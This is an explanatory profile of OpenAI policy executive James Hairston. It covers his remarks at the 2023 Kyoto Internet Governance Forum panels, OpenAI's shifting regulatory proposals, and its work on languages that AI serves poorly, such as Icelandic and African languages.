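# James Hairston on OpenAI's international policy and global AI governance

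## Who is James Hairston, and how has he engaged governments for OpenAI?

James Hairston is a policy executive at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He joined from Meta in May 2023 and served as head of international policy and partnerships, dealing with governments and institutions outside the United States. He built policy teams for Asia, Africa and Latin America. By late 2025 he had become global head of innovation policy, which covers devices and robotics, so descriptions of him as head of international policy are out of date. The fullest public record of his views on governments and AI is still from his first months at OpenAI, mainly from two panels in Kyoto in October 2023.

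### Career before OpenAI

Hairston earned a bachelor's degree in social studies from Harvard in 2007 and a law degree from Stanford in 2010. The most detailed account of his career is a biography that the Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2023) published for one of its Kyoto panels. The IGF is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. According to the biography, Hairston started as a research associate in economic policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. In the federal government, he advised the head of the Small Business Administration and worked as an analyst on the Hurricane Sandy Rebuilding Task Force.

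The storm, which hit the north-eastern United States in 2012, seems to have turned him towards technology. *Bridging the Gap*, the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's account of a talk he gave there, described the task force's job as using technology to help rebuild public services.

At Meta he handled public policy for Oculus, the virtual reality headset maker, and then for Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division, where he rose to senior director. One of his titles was head of policy for AI and the headsets. A shorter speaker profile, the IGF's *James Hairston*, says he spent a decade at the company, which would mean he joined around 2013. But the Chicago institute says he joined several years after the storm, so the starting date is uncertain.

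He drew on this work in Kyoto when a question came up about making AI governance suit children. He advised building on what child safety researchers already know, and recalled that in virtual reality, doctors and research teams could study how vulnerable people use a product in safe settings. Otherwise, he said, adults end up designing protections based on their own understanding.

### The international post

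OpenAI had a few hundred employees when Hairston joined. According to the Chicago institute, his first task was to set up the policy team, which would handle AI governance, responsible deployment and relations with governments worldwide.

About five months into the job, Hairston spoke with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and introduced himself as the person who led international policy and coordinated OpenAI's work with international institutions. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published a transcript on terms Tang set at the start of the meeting: no recording would be published, both sides would edit the transcript before its release, and Hairston could remove anything sensitive, including his own questions. The transcript is good evidence that the meeting took place and of how Hairston described his job, but it may leave out parts of the discussion.

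In October 2023, Hairston spoke on two panels at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. The first was for members of parliament from around the world. The second, on 10 October, was the forum's main session on AI, where he appeared with speakers from the US State Department, the University of Tokyo, the engineering association IEEE and Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group. The IGF posted raw captions of both panels and warned of transcription errors, so quotations from them are approximate.

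Asked at the main session what companies were doing about responsible governance, Hairston first said that OpenAI learns from academics, standards bodies and governments about harms it failed to anticipate, according to the captions of the IGF's *AI that We Want* (2023). He said OpenAI's contribution begins with admitting what it does not know. His examples were how to deal with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and how to watermark AI output so people can recognise it. He also wanted companies to invest in capacity building, which means giving officials, researchers or civil society the skills and means to use, test and oversee AI.

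The moderator, Maria Paz Canales, later asked how a company copes with so many jurisdictions at once. Hairston first mentioned the scale of the task. Countries, states and cities were all holding discussions that mattered, and it was "impossible to be in every room". He said OpenAI had to make sure it was in the right places, listened fully there, and brought research and technical help. If a company can't attend every discussion, someone there has to decide which governments get its attention.

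Hairston faced harder questions on the parliamentary panel. Its chair, Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, gave him about a minute to provide concrete examples of harm and name the specific regulation OpenAI wanted. The captions of the IGF's *Facilitating trustworthy innovation* (2023) show that he referred the members to OpenAI's system cards instead of listing harms, and singled out the card for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tested risks, limits and safeguards. The testing includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. OpenAI had just launched a network of outside experts for this work. On regulation, Hairston said that countries might reach different answers for different sectors, and that OpenAI had put much of its own effort into frontier models, the most capable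 general-purpose AI models of their time.

A legislator who wanted to know which rules OpenAI would accept would not find the answer in a system card, even though the card has far more detail than anyone could give in a minute. The company also writes the card about its own product.

Hairston's other, more practical suggestion to the members was that civil servants should first use AI tools in low-risk internal work, learn where the tools fail, and report the failures back. Officials would then know more about what they were regulating. OpenAI would also gain testers and, presumably, customers, though Hairston did not describe the benefits in those terms.

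### The listening tour

At both panels Hairston traced his approach to a "listening tour" that OpenAI had made around the world. He was almost certainly referring to the trip described in OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). Over four weeks in May and June, a team led by the chief executive, Sam Altman, visited 25 cities in 22 countries and met users, developers, the public and dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state. Hairston had only just joined OpenAI. Co-founders or employees accompanied Altman, depending on the place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to improve ChatGPT's performance in languages other than English*, but no account of the trip puts Hairston in a particular city. When Hairston said "we" in Kyoto, he may have meant the company. He also spoke of several months of listening, so he may have been counting later meetings.

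Hairston's account of what the company heard differs from the official one. OpenAI called the message from leaders "remarkably consistent" and said they wanted the benefits for their citizens, guardrails against present and future risks, and safety commitments from the leading laboratories. Hairston told the parliamentarians that concerns were "very different all over the world", and so were the proposed solutions. Both accounts can be true, because nearly every government will agree that it wants benefits and guardrails, but governments disagree about which risk comes first and what to do about it. The difference in emphasis matters for policy. Shared concerns support the case for a global framework, which OpenAI reported that policymakers were willing to explore, while differing concerns are a reason to leave much of the response to each country.

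A critic could object to the whole exercise because OpenAI chose the cities and the people it met, then wrote the summary itself. The summary includes vivid examples of people who like the product, such as Nigerian pupils who use ChatGPT to break down hard topics and a French grocery chain that uses OpenAI's tools to cut food waste. It covers people's worries (misinformation, lost livelihoods and the security risks of stronger models) in one sentence, without saying who raised them or where. Nobody outside the company can tell from the summary what OpenAI heard but left out.

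Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023) described the tour as also being an attempt to capitalise on interest in generative AI and influence regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a report for TIME, wrote that Altman spent the tour telling audiences in world capitals that AI needed global regulation, yet OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials to weaken significant parts of the AI Act, the bloc's AI law, in ways that would lighten its own burden. The report drew on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

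OpenAI has a partial defence. Altman had said that current systems did not need big regulatory changes but that later ones soon would, a view consistent with both calling for global rules and opposing parts of the AI Act. Governments also need to hear from developers. Seth Center, the State Department's representative on the Kyoto panel, said that no government he had talked to believed it understood these models, and that officials needed companies' experts as well as civil society. Neither point answers the complaint about selection, however. Unlike most public consultations, a company's tour has no published question or deadline and is not open to anyone who wants to reply, and the people the company meets have no claim to a response.

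Other speakers in Kyoto raised similar objections. Sibal told Hairston that listening to communities was different from giving them the resources to act. Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative spoke of "centers of power", meaning those who hold the technical knowledge and own the technology. She also said visa problems had kept several of her colleagues away from the forum. Although the meeting was open to everyone, a company could listen only to the people who had managed to get there.

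### From one team to regional offices

Hiring people in the regions is one way around the problem of size. In April 2024 OpenAI recruited its first employee in India, Pragya Misra, to run public policy and partnerships there. Phartiyal (2024), in *OpenAI makes first India hire*, noted that she had worked for the caller-identification company Truecaller and, earlier, for Meta, where she led WhatsApp's campaign against misinformation. Phartiyal presented the appointment, which came during a national election, as part of OpenAI's effort to secure favourable rules.

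Emmanuel Lubanzadio became OpenAI's Africa lead in early 2025, after running government relations in Africa for Twitter and advising a UNICEF project on internet access. Within four months he had addressed policymakers at a summit in Rwanda and attended a technology conference in Morocco. In *Emmanuel Lubanzadio, OpenAI’s Africa Lead, is running a marathon*, he told TechCabal that the work consists of listening to concerns and explaining one's position, which is close to how Hairston described it in Kyoto. Neither report mentions Hairston, and his part in the two appointments is unknown.

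These jobs sit in Global Affairs, OpenAI's government and public policy team. In the job notice *Head of Asia-Pacific, Global Affairs*, OpenAI sought someone to build relationships with heads of state, ministers and regulators, to "anticipate and shape" legislation on frontier AI, and to run campaigns that combine policy work with product launches and commercial objectives. A later notice, *Head of APAC Growth Markets, Global Affairs*, describes the team as working alongside the staff who bring products to market. An official who meets a regional head is therefore talking to someone whose job is to gather views for the company, influence the law and help the business grow.

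OpenAI's international work no longer has one obvious leader. In September 2025 the company asked for a meeting with Australia's finance minister, Katy Gallagher, and put forward Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, and Sandy Kunvatanagarn, its head of policy for Asia-Pacific. The Department of Finance told Gallagher in its *Ministerial Meeting Brief* that Kwon had been leading negotiations on partnerships with other countries. The former British chancellor George Osborne now leads OpenAI for Countries, the programme responsible for those partnerships, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI reveals major hire to lead global Stargate data center expansion*. Sanghyun Lee, who spent nearly nine years at Google, runs Asia-Pacific affairs from Singapore, according to *OpenAI names Sanghyun Lee Apac global affairs head*.

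Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom, took on the broadest policy role. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) that she joined as vice president of global policy in January 2026. She is the closest Hairston has to a successor on the international side, although her role is more senior and broader than his was. The team has kept growing since, both in the United States and abroad. Axios reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) three hires in September to work on US state policy.

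### Innovation policy and the Chicago talk

Hairston was OpenAI's head of global innovation policy as of 16 April 2026, the latest dated evidence of his post, when the Data Science Institute introduced him by that title at a talk to University of Chicago students. Nothing published since appears to put him in another role. The job takes him back towards the kind of hardware he dealt with at Meta. Ticong (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* that OpenAI had largely shelved its early work on robots but was recruiting for it again by May 2026.

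In the Chicago talk he described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and stressed how far it had already spread, from a niche research tool to a layer beneath almost all knowledge work. He had used the same comparison earlier in Kyoto, after other panellists raised it, to argue that schools, hospitals and banks would each adopt AI at their own pace and make their own decisions about it.

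Hairston called 2025 the year of AI and coding and 2026 the year of AI and science. He borrowed a phrase from the researcher Gašper Beguš to compare AI to a metal detector for hypotheses, which speeds up discovery by showing scientists where to look. He said OpenAI was working with universities around the world on the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics and physics.

Hairston brought government into the talk through economics, pointing the students to OpenAI's white paper on industrial policy and a new grant programme for ideas from outside the company. The programme invites researchers and policy thinkers to test OpenAI's assumptions and propose their own frameworks, particularly on job losses and the risk that AI's benefits will go to a few. This goes further than the 2023 tour because OpenAI pays people to challenge its views and gives them time to work out an alternative. But OpenAI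 still chooses whom to fund, and it has a large stake in these questions.

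## What has he said about regulating AI across countries?

In Kyoto, James Hairston argued that countries should write their own rules for most uses of AI but work together on the safety of the most capable models. He made this argument in parts, mostly in answer to questions, at a panel with members of parliament on 8 October 2023 and at the forum's main AI session two days later. He did not name any law he wanted a country to pass.

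### National rules and international safety

At the first panel, Prateek Sibal asked for OpenAI's position on regulation and how it relates to innovation. Hairston replied that there was no "one size fits all" solution, and that the relationship was less clear-cut than a spectrum from regulation to innovation. According to the IGF's raw captions, he saw plenty of room for countries, regions and international institutions to make rules "by sector, by area of harm". His examples of sectors were law, health and financial services. This approach would allow one country to let doctors use a chatbot to help with diagnoses and its neighbour to forbid it.

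He expected countries to diverge a lot but treated the most capable models as an exception. In his closing remarks, he asked countries to keep collaborating on long-term safety. He did not explain why these models need common rules. Three years later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), gave a reason in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*: models and expertise move across borders, and a failure in one country could do damage far outside it.

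The two levels are hard to separate because one model can fall under both, and Hairston offered no test for deciding which applies. GPT-4 was a frontier model, but Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had already listed a bank's financial advisers and a platform for lawyers among its users. If GPT-4 invents a figure in financial advice, a national regulator could treat this as a banking problem or as a fault in the model that calls for international attention.

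At the main session he rejected the idea that governments must choose between reducing short-term harms and protecting the long-term safety of humanity. OpenAI thought both needed work. Few people would disagree, but a parliament with a small staff still has to decide which to address first.

A viewer in Iran asked whether the United Nations could help manage the risks of AI. According to the IGF captions, Hairston answered that governments could draw on existing treaties and human rights law, then set new standards where they found gaps. He gave a similar answer when an audience member from a Canadian university asked about the workers in poorer countries who help to create AI. He said that protections won by workers in other industries should also cover these workers, and that people should move quickly to fix existing law where it fell short. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, however,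 so a government would still have to turn them into duties for companies.

Hairston also wanted the IGF and other international institutions to agree on benchmarks, or shared tests that define good performance and measure progress against it. The IGF can't make binding decisions, so its benchmarks would have force only if regulators, buyers or standards bodies adopted them. Agreement may also be difficult. Clara Neppel of IEEE told the same session that "transparency" can mean different things to developers and users, and that IEEE had written a standard defining different levels of it.

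### Answers under questioning

When Sibal pressed him on which regulation OpenAI wanted, Hairston pointed to system cards and then to the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up that July. OpenAI's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), described an industry body that would support safety research, identify best practices, share information with governments and build a public library of tests. Membership was open to developers of frontier models, defined as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every model then in use, including GPT-4.

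Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to the Forum's news list. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum for a commercial purpose, exchanging information to catch Chinese competitors that extract results from their models, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. Some of this work could make the public safer, but it isn't regulation, because a parliament can't use the Forum to impose rules on anyone.

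OpenAI had been more specific in May 2023, when it proposed licences for powerful models and an international authority to inspect the most powerful ones. Hairston mentioned neither proposal at either panel, although Sibal had reminded him that his chief executive was calling for regulation. He may have thought that licensing frontier developers had little to do with the parliaments represented, few of which had such a company to license.

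At the main session, a questioner from the Governance Lab who gave his name as José asked for a yes or no answer on whether OpenAI had an emergency shutdown procedure in case one of its models proved dangerous. Hairston said that OpenAI accepts reports of harm and security problems and "can turn our tools off by geography". He added that the question probably raised many issues beyond switching access on and off, and offered to follow up.

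The claim is plausible. OpenAI ran its strongest models on its own services and, as Altman told the Senate, shared their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only with Microsoft, so it could cut off customers. But blocking users in a country would not stop OpenAI from running a model internally, or stop a thief from using copied weights. Hairston also did not say who would decide on a shutdown or what evidence they would need. A company that can switch off its tools country by country can also withdraw from a country whose rules it dislikes, which gives it some leverage over legislators.

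A South African member of parliament asked whether governments could use AI to build their regulatory systems. Hairston talked instead about synthetic data, which machines generate to train other models. He thought it might fill gaps in language or regional coverage, as long as people, standards bodies and security testers stayed involved.

### The case for binding rules

Judge Eliamani Laltaika of Tanzania, who had taught cybersecurity law for ten years, urged the parliamentarians to legislate immediately. He said they could start with a few problems that already affected their people, without understanding all of AI, and change the law later if it went wrong. He was speaking partly as a judge who would rather have a statute, because without one, courts in the common law tradition can look for answers anywhere in the world. He also said a law did not have to prohibit anything. It could,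 for example, require companies that invest in AI to train engineers from local universities.

Laltaika suggested either adding sections to existing laws on education, data protection, intellectual property and cybercrime, or passing a single AI act. The first option looks a lot like Hairston's sector-by-sector approach, and the two men differed mainly on urgency. They also differed on global rules. Laltaika wanted countries to bring their own positions to international talks, and quoted a Masai proverb that nobody should go to a community meeting without one.

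Two other speakers complicated the argument. Nicola Morini Bianzino, chief technology officer at the consultancy EY, warned that legislators who don't understand the technology could apply road rules to aeroplanes. Sarah Opendi, a Ugandan member of parliament, thought that AI affects too many sectors for piecemeal amendments and called for a specific AI law. Her point also counts against Hairston's approach, under which a general-purpose model could face a different regulator in every sector and a harm that belongs to no sector might have no regulator.

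In his closing remarks, Hairston took up one part of the judge's argument, that law can facilitate. He suggested that governments set challenges for using AI on local problems, and did not discuss what they should prohibit.

Speakers at the main session disagreed about the voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency that OpenAI and other AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Hairston called them a responsibility that OpenAI had to keep acting on. Seth Center of the State Department defended them as a fast first step, "a bridge to something harder". He said that companies that sign up put their reputations at risk, and that outsiders can hold them to account if the promises involve measurable technical actions. He added that binding law has the same problem, because regulators also have to know what to measure.

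Neppel thought voluntary measures had a limit. In her view, companies should respect human rights and the rule of law, but maintaining them is not a company's business, and she wanted a democratic process to set certain red lines. For some high-risk uses, she called for independent bodies to check compliance, since a company that certifies itself has different incentives. Center agreed with at least part of this. He said that nobody could rely solely on developers to hold themselves accountable and that outsiders needed some way to audit them. Otherwise, a company could break a promise without hurting its reputation, because nobody would find out.

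A moderator asked Center whether AI needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. He said the comparison was imperfect because private companies build most AI, whereas nuclear control was a matter between states, and because inspectors would have to verify something quite different. He also said people demanding a global AI institution should be a little more patient, since 12 years passed between 1945 and the IAEA's founding in 1957. Neppel also doubted the nuclear model, because AI has so many uses, and preferred an independent panel like the one that advises governments on climate change.

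### OpenAI's changing proposals

OpenAI was among those who had made the nuclear comparison. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an international authority for systems far more capable than people. It would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The three also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

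Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The authority would also let individual countries decide some matters, such as what an AI is allowed to say. Hairston took a softer position in Kyoto, with the same division between national choices and international safety but no inspectors.

Altman had gone further in the Senate the week before. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that he said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke that licence. In written testimony, he asked for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and attention to how licensing could work globally.

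Hairston has no known public remarks on regulation or the international AI summits from 2024 onward. Altman and Lehane explained OpenAI's later positions, and nothing links Hairston to those positions.

By March 2025 OpenAI's message had changed. Lehane told Axios (2025) that the biggest risk might be missing out on AI's opportunities. OpenAI now wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and proposed that companies volunteer their models for government testing in return for protection from liability under those state laws. Two months later Altman told senators that staying ahead of China would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. A new administration had taken office, and Lehane said OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going".

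In 2026 OpenAI moved back towards binding rules. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported in May that the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member. The Edge Singapore reported that such a body could resemble the IAEA. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a law requiring the government to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would do the testing once it had the staff and expertise. Large developers would also have to pay for an independent audit every year.

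Unlike the 2023 licence, the June plan would not let the government block a model's release. The government could evaluate the model and recommend changes, but the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new institution needs time to build its competence, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique, contrasted the plan with a framework that lets the government block or reverse deployments that fail. If an evaluator found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, the main penalty would be bad publicity, much as it was under the voluntary commitments.

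Current oversight is weaker still. The US government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release under a voluntary framework that the White House does not plan to publish, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Altman said OpenAI "of course" took part, and that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. He had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after his 2023 testimony.

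In September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Neppel had told Hairston's panel something similar three years earlier. OpenAI now wanted compatible international standards for measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, going well beyond switching off access by country. But he did not say who could force a company to stop, and he still pointed to the June plan as the path for federal law.

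### Brazil's AI bill

The general AI bill now before Brazil's Congress, PL 2338/2023, is a useful test of Hairston's approach, though he did not mention it in Kyoto and it is unclear what OpenAI has asked of the country's legislators. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, based on their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each class, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. Tersandro Vilela, writing for BSB Capital, listed four levels: excessive, high, medium and low. Systems with excessive risk would be illegal, including weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention and software that predicts crimes.

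This fits Hairston's view that countries can make rules by area of harm, but it fits less well with OpenAI's proposals, which are mostly based on how capable a model is. A simple program that predicts who will commit a crime would fall far below any frontier threshold, yet Brazil would ban it. The two kinds of law could coexist, but a developer that met every frontier standard would still have to deal with Brazil's rules on how people use its models.

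The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. A Chamber committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) compiled the outside speakers' contributions. There is no comparable record of OpenAI's listening tour.

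The government has added a companion bill that would create a national system for regulating AI. An opinion piece in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that the main bill promises businesses predictability but could have the opposite effect if the Chamber leaves it unchanged. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the text was still being prepared and first needed an agreement with the Senate.

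By 16 July Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had no general AI law to follow, but they faced immediate and strict requirements from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court. Laltaika had similarly warned the parliamentarians in Kyoto that if they didn't write the rules, judges would have to find their own.

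## What has he said about countries that AI serves poorly, and what has OpenAI done there?

At the first Kyoto panel, a Ghanaian member of parliament asked James Hairston how an AI farming tool built on data from Texas could help a farmer in Ghana, and how OpenAI was working with African data providers.

Hairston accepted the criticism. According to the IGF captions, he said that OpenAI's models had learned mostly from the English-language web and performed worse outside the most widely spoken languages, and that this had to change, "full stop".

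But he answered a question about farming as if it were about language. A model could write perfect Twi, one of Ghana's main languages, and still give advice on crops and seasons suited to Texas. He also did not name an African data provider, and his example of a partnership was Iceland, which is far richer than Ghana.

### Why scarce text makes a model worse

A language model learns by predicting text from the words that come before it. If a language has little writing online, the model encounters some of its words and constructions rarely or never, so it makes more mistakes than it does in a language with plenty, and it learns fewer of the facts that people record in that language.

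The shortage is severe in Africa. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that Russian accounts for about 13% of the non-English documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training models, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%. The team, led by the African language research community Masakhane, also ranked 14 African languages by the amount of text available and by how well OpenAI's GPT-4o handled them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team treats this as suggestive because it covers only 14 languages.

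The way models process text adds to the problem. They split it into fragments from a vocabulary that developers fix before training. Common English words are often a single fragment, while words in smaller languages break into several. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, points out that the computation a model needs typically grows with the square of the number of fragments. A passage that breaks into twice as many fragments would therefore need about four times the computation, which makes the model more expensive to use in that language.

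Ghana has a further difficulty because its official language is English. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* shows that when GPT-4 was asked in Icelandic who was president, it named Iceland's president, but when asked in English, it named Joe Biden. When a Ghanaian farmer writes in English, the language gives the model no such clue about where the farm is.

### What Iceland gave OpenAI

The Iceland pilot grew out of a visit by the country's president and culture minister to American technology companies in May 2022. The Icelandic software company Miðeind then began working with OpenAI to find out how much effort it would take to teach GPT-4 Icelandic, which has roughly 350,000 speakers.

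Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers. For each prompt, GPT-4 generated four answers, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal reply. OpenAI then used these choices and edits to train the model further. The company said the method produced results with 100 examples, whereas Miðeind's earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had been disappointing. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because GPT-4 was already a much stronger model than GPT-3.

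GPT-4 still made many errors after the first round of training. For example, it correctly answered that Icelandic babies nap outside in prams, but the answer needed corrections to its grammar and spelling. OpenAI gave examples like this one but no scores from before and after the training, so it is hard to tell how much the volunteers improved the model.

Iceland later contributed more, and by September 2024 it had made more than 4 billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, along with tests of the language. According to Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model, and Miðeind's tests found gradual improvement with each update. Miðeind also reported problems with rare letters and with text being split into inefficient fragments, which helped OpenAI improve its handling of many languages. GPT-4o came with a larger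 and more multilingual vocabulary.

Few countries could repeat this quickly. Iceland's parliament voted unanimously in 2014 to address the state of the language in the digital age, and a publicly funded programme from 2019 to 2023 paid for collections of text, voice recordings and software. The programme negotiated with the writers' union, and authors contributed book manuscripts on condition that the programme cut them into fragments of about 500 words and shuffled them, so that no model could reproduce a whole book. The ministry doesn't promise that this will work for every language, and advises communities to start by realistically assessing their money, people and existing text.

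Arsyllfa reported that OpenAI has since made a similar agreement with Wales, under which the Welsh Government supplies training data. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said at the time that the company was also working on Hausa and Yoruba, according to Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*.

Governments that sign up to this are in effect subsidising OpenAI's product. They may still think it worthwhile. People will use ChatGPT whether or not it works well in their language, and a government that wants its language to survive has reason to get that language into the tools people already use. Iceland also released its data under open licences, so OpenAI's competitors can use it too.

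In Kyoto, Prateek Sibal told Hairston that communities needed resources as well as a chance to be heard. He was talking about Masakhane, whose researchers were already building datasets in African languages, and he suggested that OpenAI engage with them. Hairston did not take up the suggestion in his closing remarks. Iceland's language experts could draw on a state budget, but Masakhane's 2026 report depended on a grant through MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests.

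### Feedback from governments and testers

Hairston advised civil servants to try AI tools and report the failures, partly because he wanted governments to tell OpenAI where its models fell short in local languages. Miðeind's tests are the best evidence that such feedback can work, since OpenAI's developers used them as a guide and changed the models as a result. The tests also show that giving this kind of feedback takes considerable expertise.

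That expertise is scarce in many of the countries with the largest gaps. Azime and colleagues found that only 12 of 54 African countries had a national AI policy. Most respondents to their questionnaire were unsure or unaware of their government's AI strategy. An official who tries a chatbot at work may notice that its Hausa is poor, but it takes linguists and engineers to turn that observation into a test a developer can use. Hairston called for building this capacity but did not say who should pay for it.

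The chair of Nepal's youth IGF told the main session that 40% of people in Nepal and the wider region were still offline, and asked how developing economies could enter the digital era and help shape it. Hairston also invited testers in Nepal and elsewhere to report linguistic failures, misinformation and other harms through OpenAI's red teaming network. Their reports could make a model safer for Nepalis who use it, but would not help those who are offline.

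OpenAI paid the network's members, sought geographic diversity and fluency in more than one language, and did not require technical skills. But members might work as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI chose who tested what. Members also worked under non-disclosure agreements, so a tester who found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Nepali might be unable to warn Nepal's health ministry. OpenAI noted that it had published many earlier findings itself.

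OpenAI's later testing was very different from the local testing that Hairston had described to the questioner from Nepal. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 400 external testers and experts, who put in over 5,000 hours. They concentrated on planning violent attacks, biological weapons, ways around the model's safeguards, and hidden instructions that hijack it. These are sensible things to test in a frontier model, and Microsoft's own testers noticed improvements across several languages.

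### The democratic inputs grants

Hairston also pointed the Nepali questioner to a grant programme meant to find out what different communities want from AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) had offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winning teams had members from 12 countries and tried methods such as video discussions, public audits of models and new ways of voting.

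Several teams ran into the inequalities Hairston had talked about. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people across the digital divide, and that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in person as well as online, but struggled to transcribe them because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's own Whisper performed poorly in Tagalog and other major Filipino languages. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform to pay African creatives who helped machines learn about their designs and backgrounds, which comes closer to what Sibal asked for.

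Some teams also found that opinions changed from day to day, which makes it hard to turn a single consultation into lasting rules.

OpenAI set up a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Researchers then had a model apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, to the same answers. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) said the company would adopt some changes based on the disagreements and defer or reject others.

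The programme led to changes in the rules, which most corporate consultations do not. But about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Although participants could explain their choices in their own language, the English requirement excluded most of the people Hairston had said the models served badly. OpenAI acknowledged that the requirement biased the sample.

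### Data workers and synthetic data

Human feedback takes a lot of labour, and Iceland's volunteers are not typical of the people who provide it. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama, a contractor OpenAI used in Kenya, paid workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text, some of it describing violence and child sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels to build a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT.

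Asked at the main session about media reports of such work, Hairston called for existing labour protections to cover it. According to the IGF captions, he also said that people should receive proper compensation, that someone must deal with abuses when they occur, and that companies and monitoring groups would have to stay vigilant. He did not mention Kenya or say how OpenAI checked its contractors. Extending those protections is reasonable, but a company that buys the labour can also write pay and psychological support into its contracts without waiting for a new law.

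Synthetic data could reduce the need for human work. Hairston had suggested using it to fill gaps in languages, though he told the same session it was "not a panacea". A model has to know a language fairly well before it can write useful training text in it.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Fridriksdottir and colleagues show that Icelandic AI benchmarks built from unchecked synthetic or machine-translated text commonly contain severely flawed questions. They didn't study training data, but the same errors could get into it. Hairston had insisted on keeping people involved, which for a small language means finding and paying fluent speakers.

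### Have OpenAI's models caught up?

OpenAI's models have improved a lot in African languages, from a low base. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On one test, OpenAI reported, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 26.1 in Hausa. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English and 58.5 in Hausa, which cut the gap from 54 points to 35.

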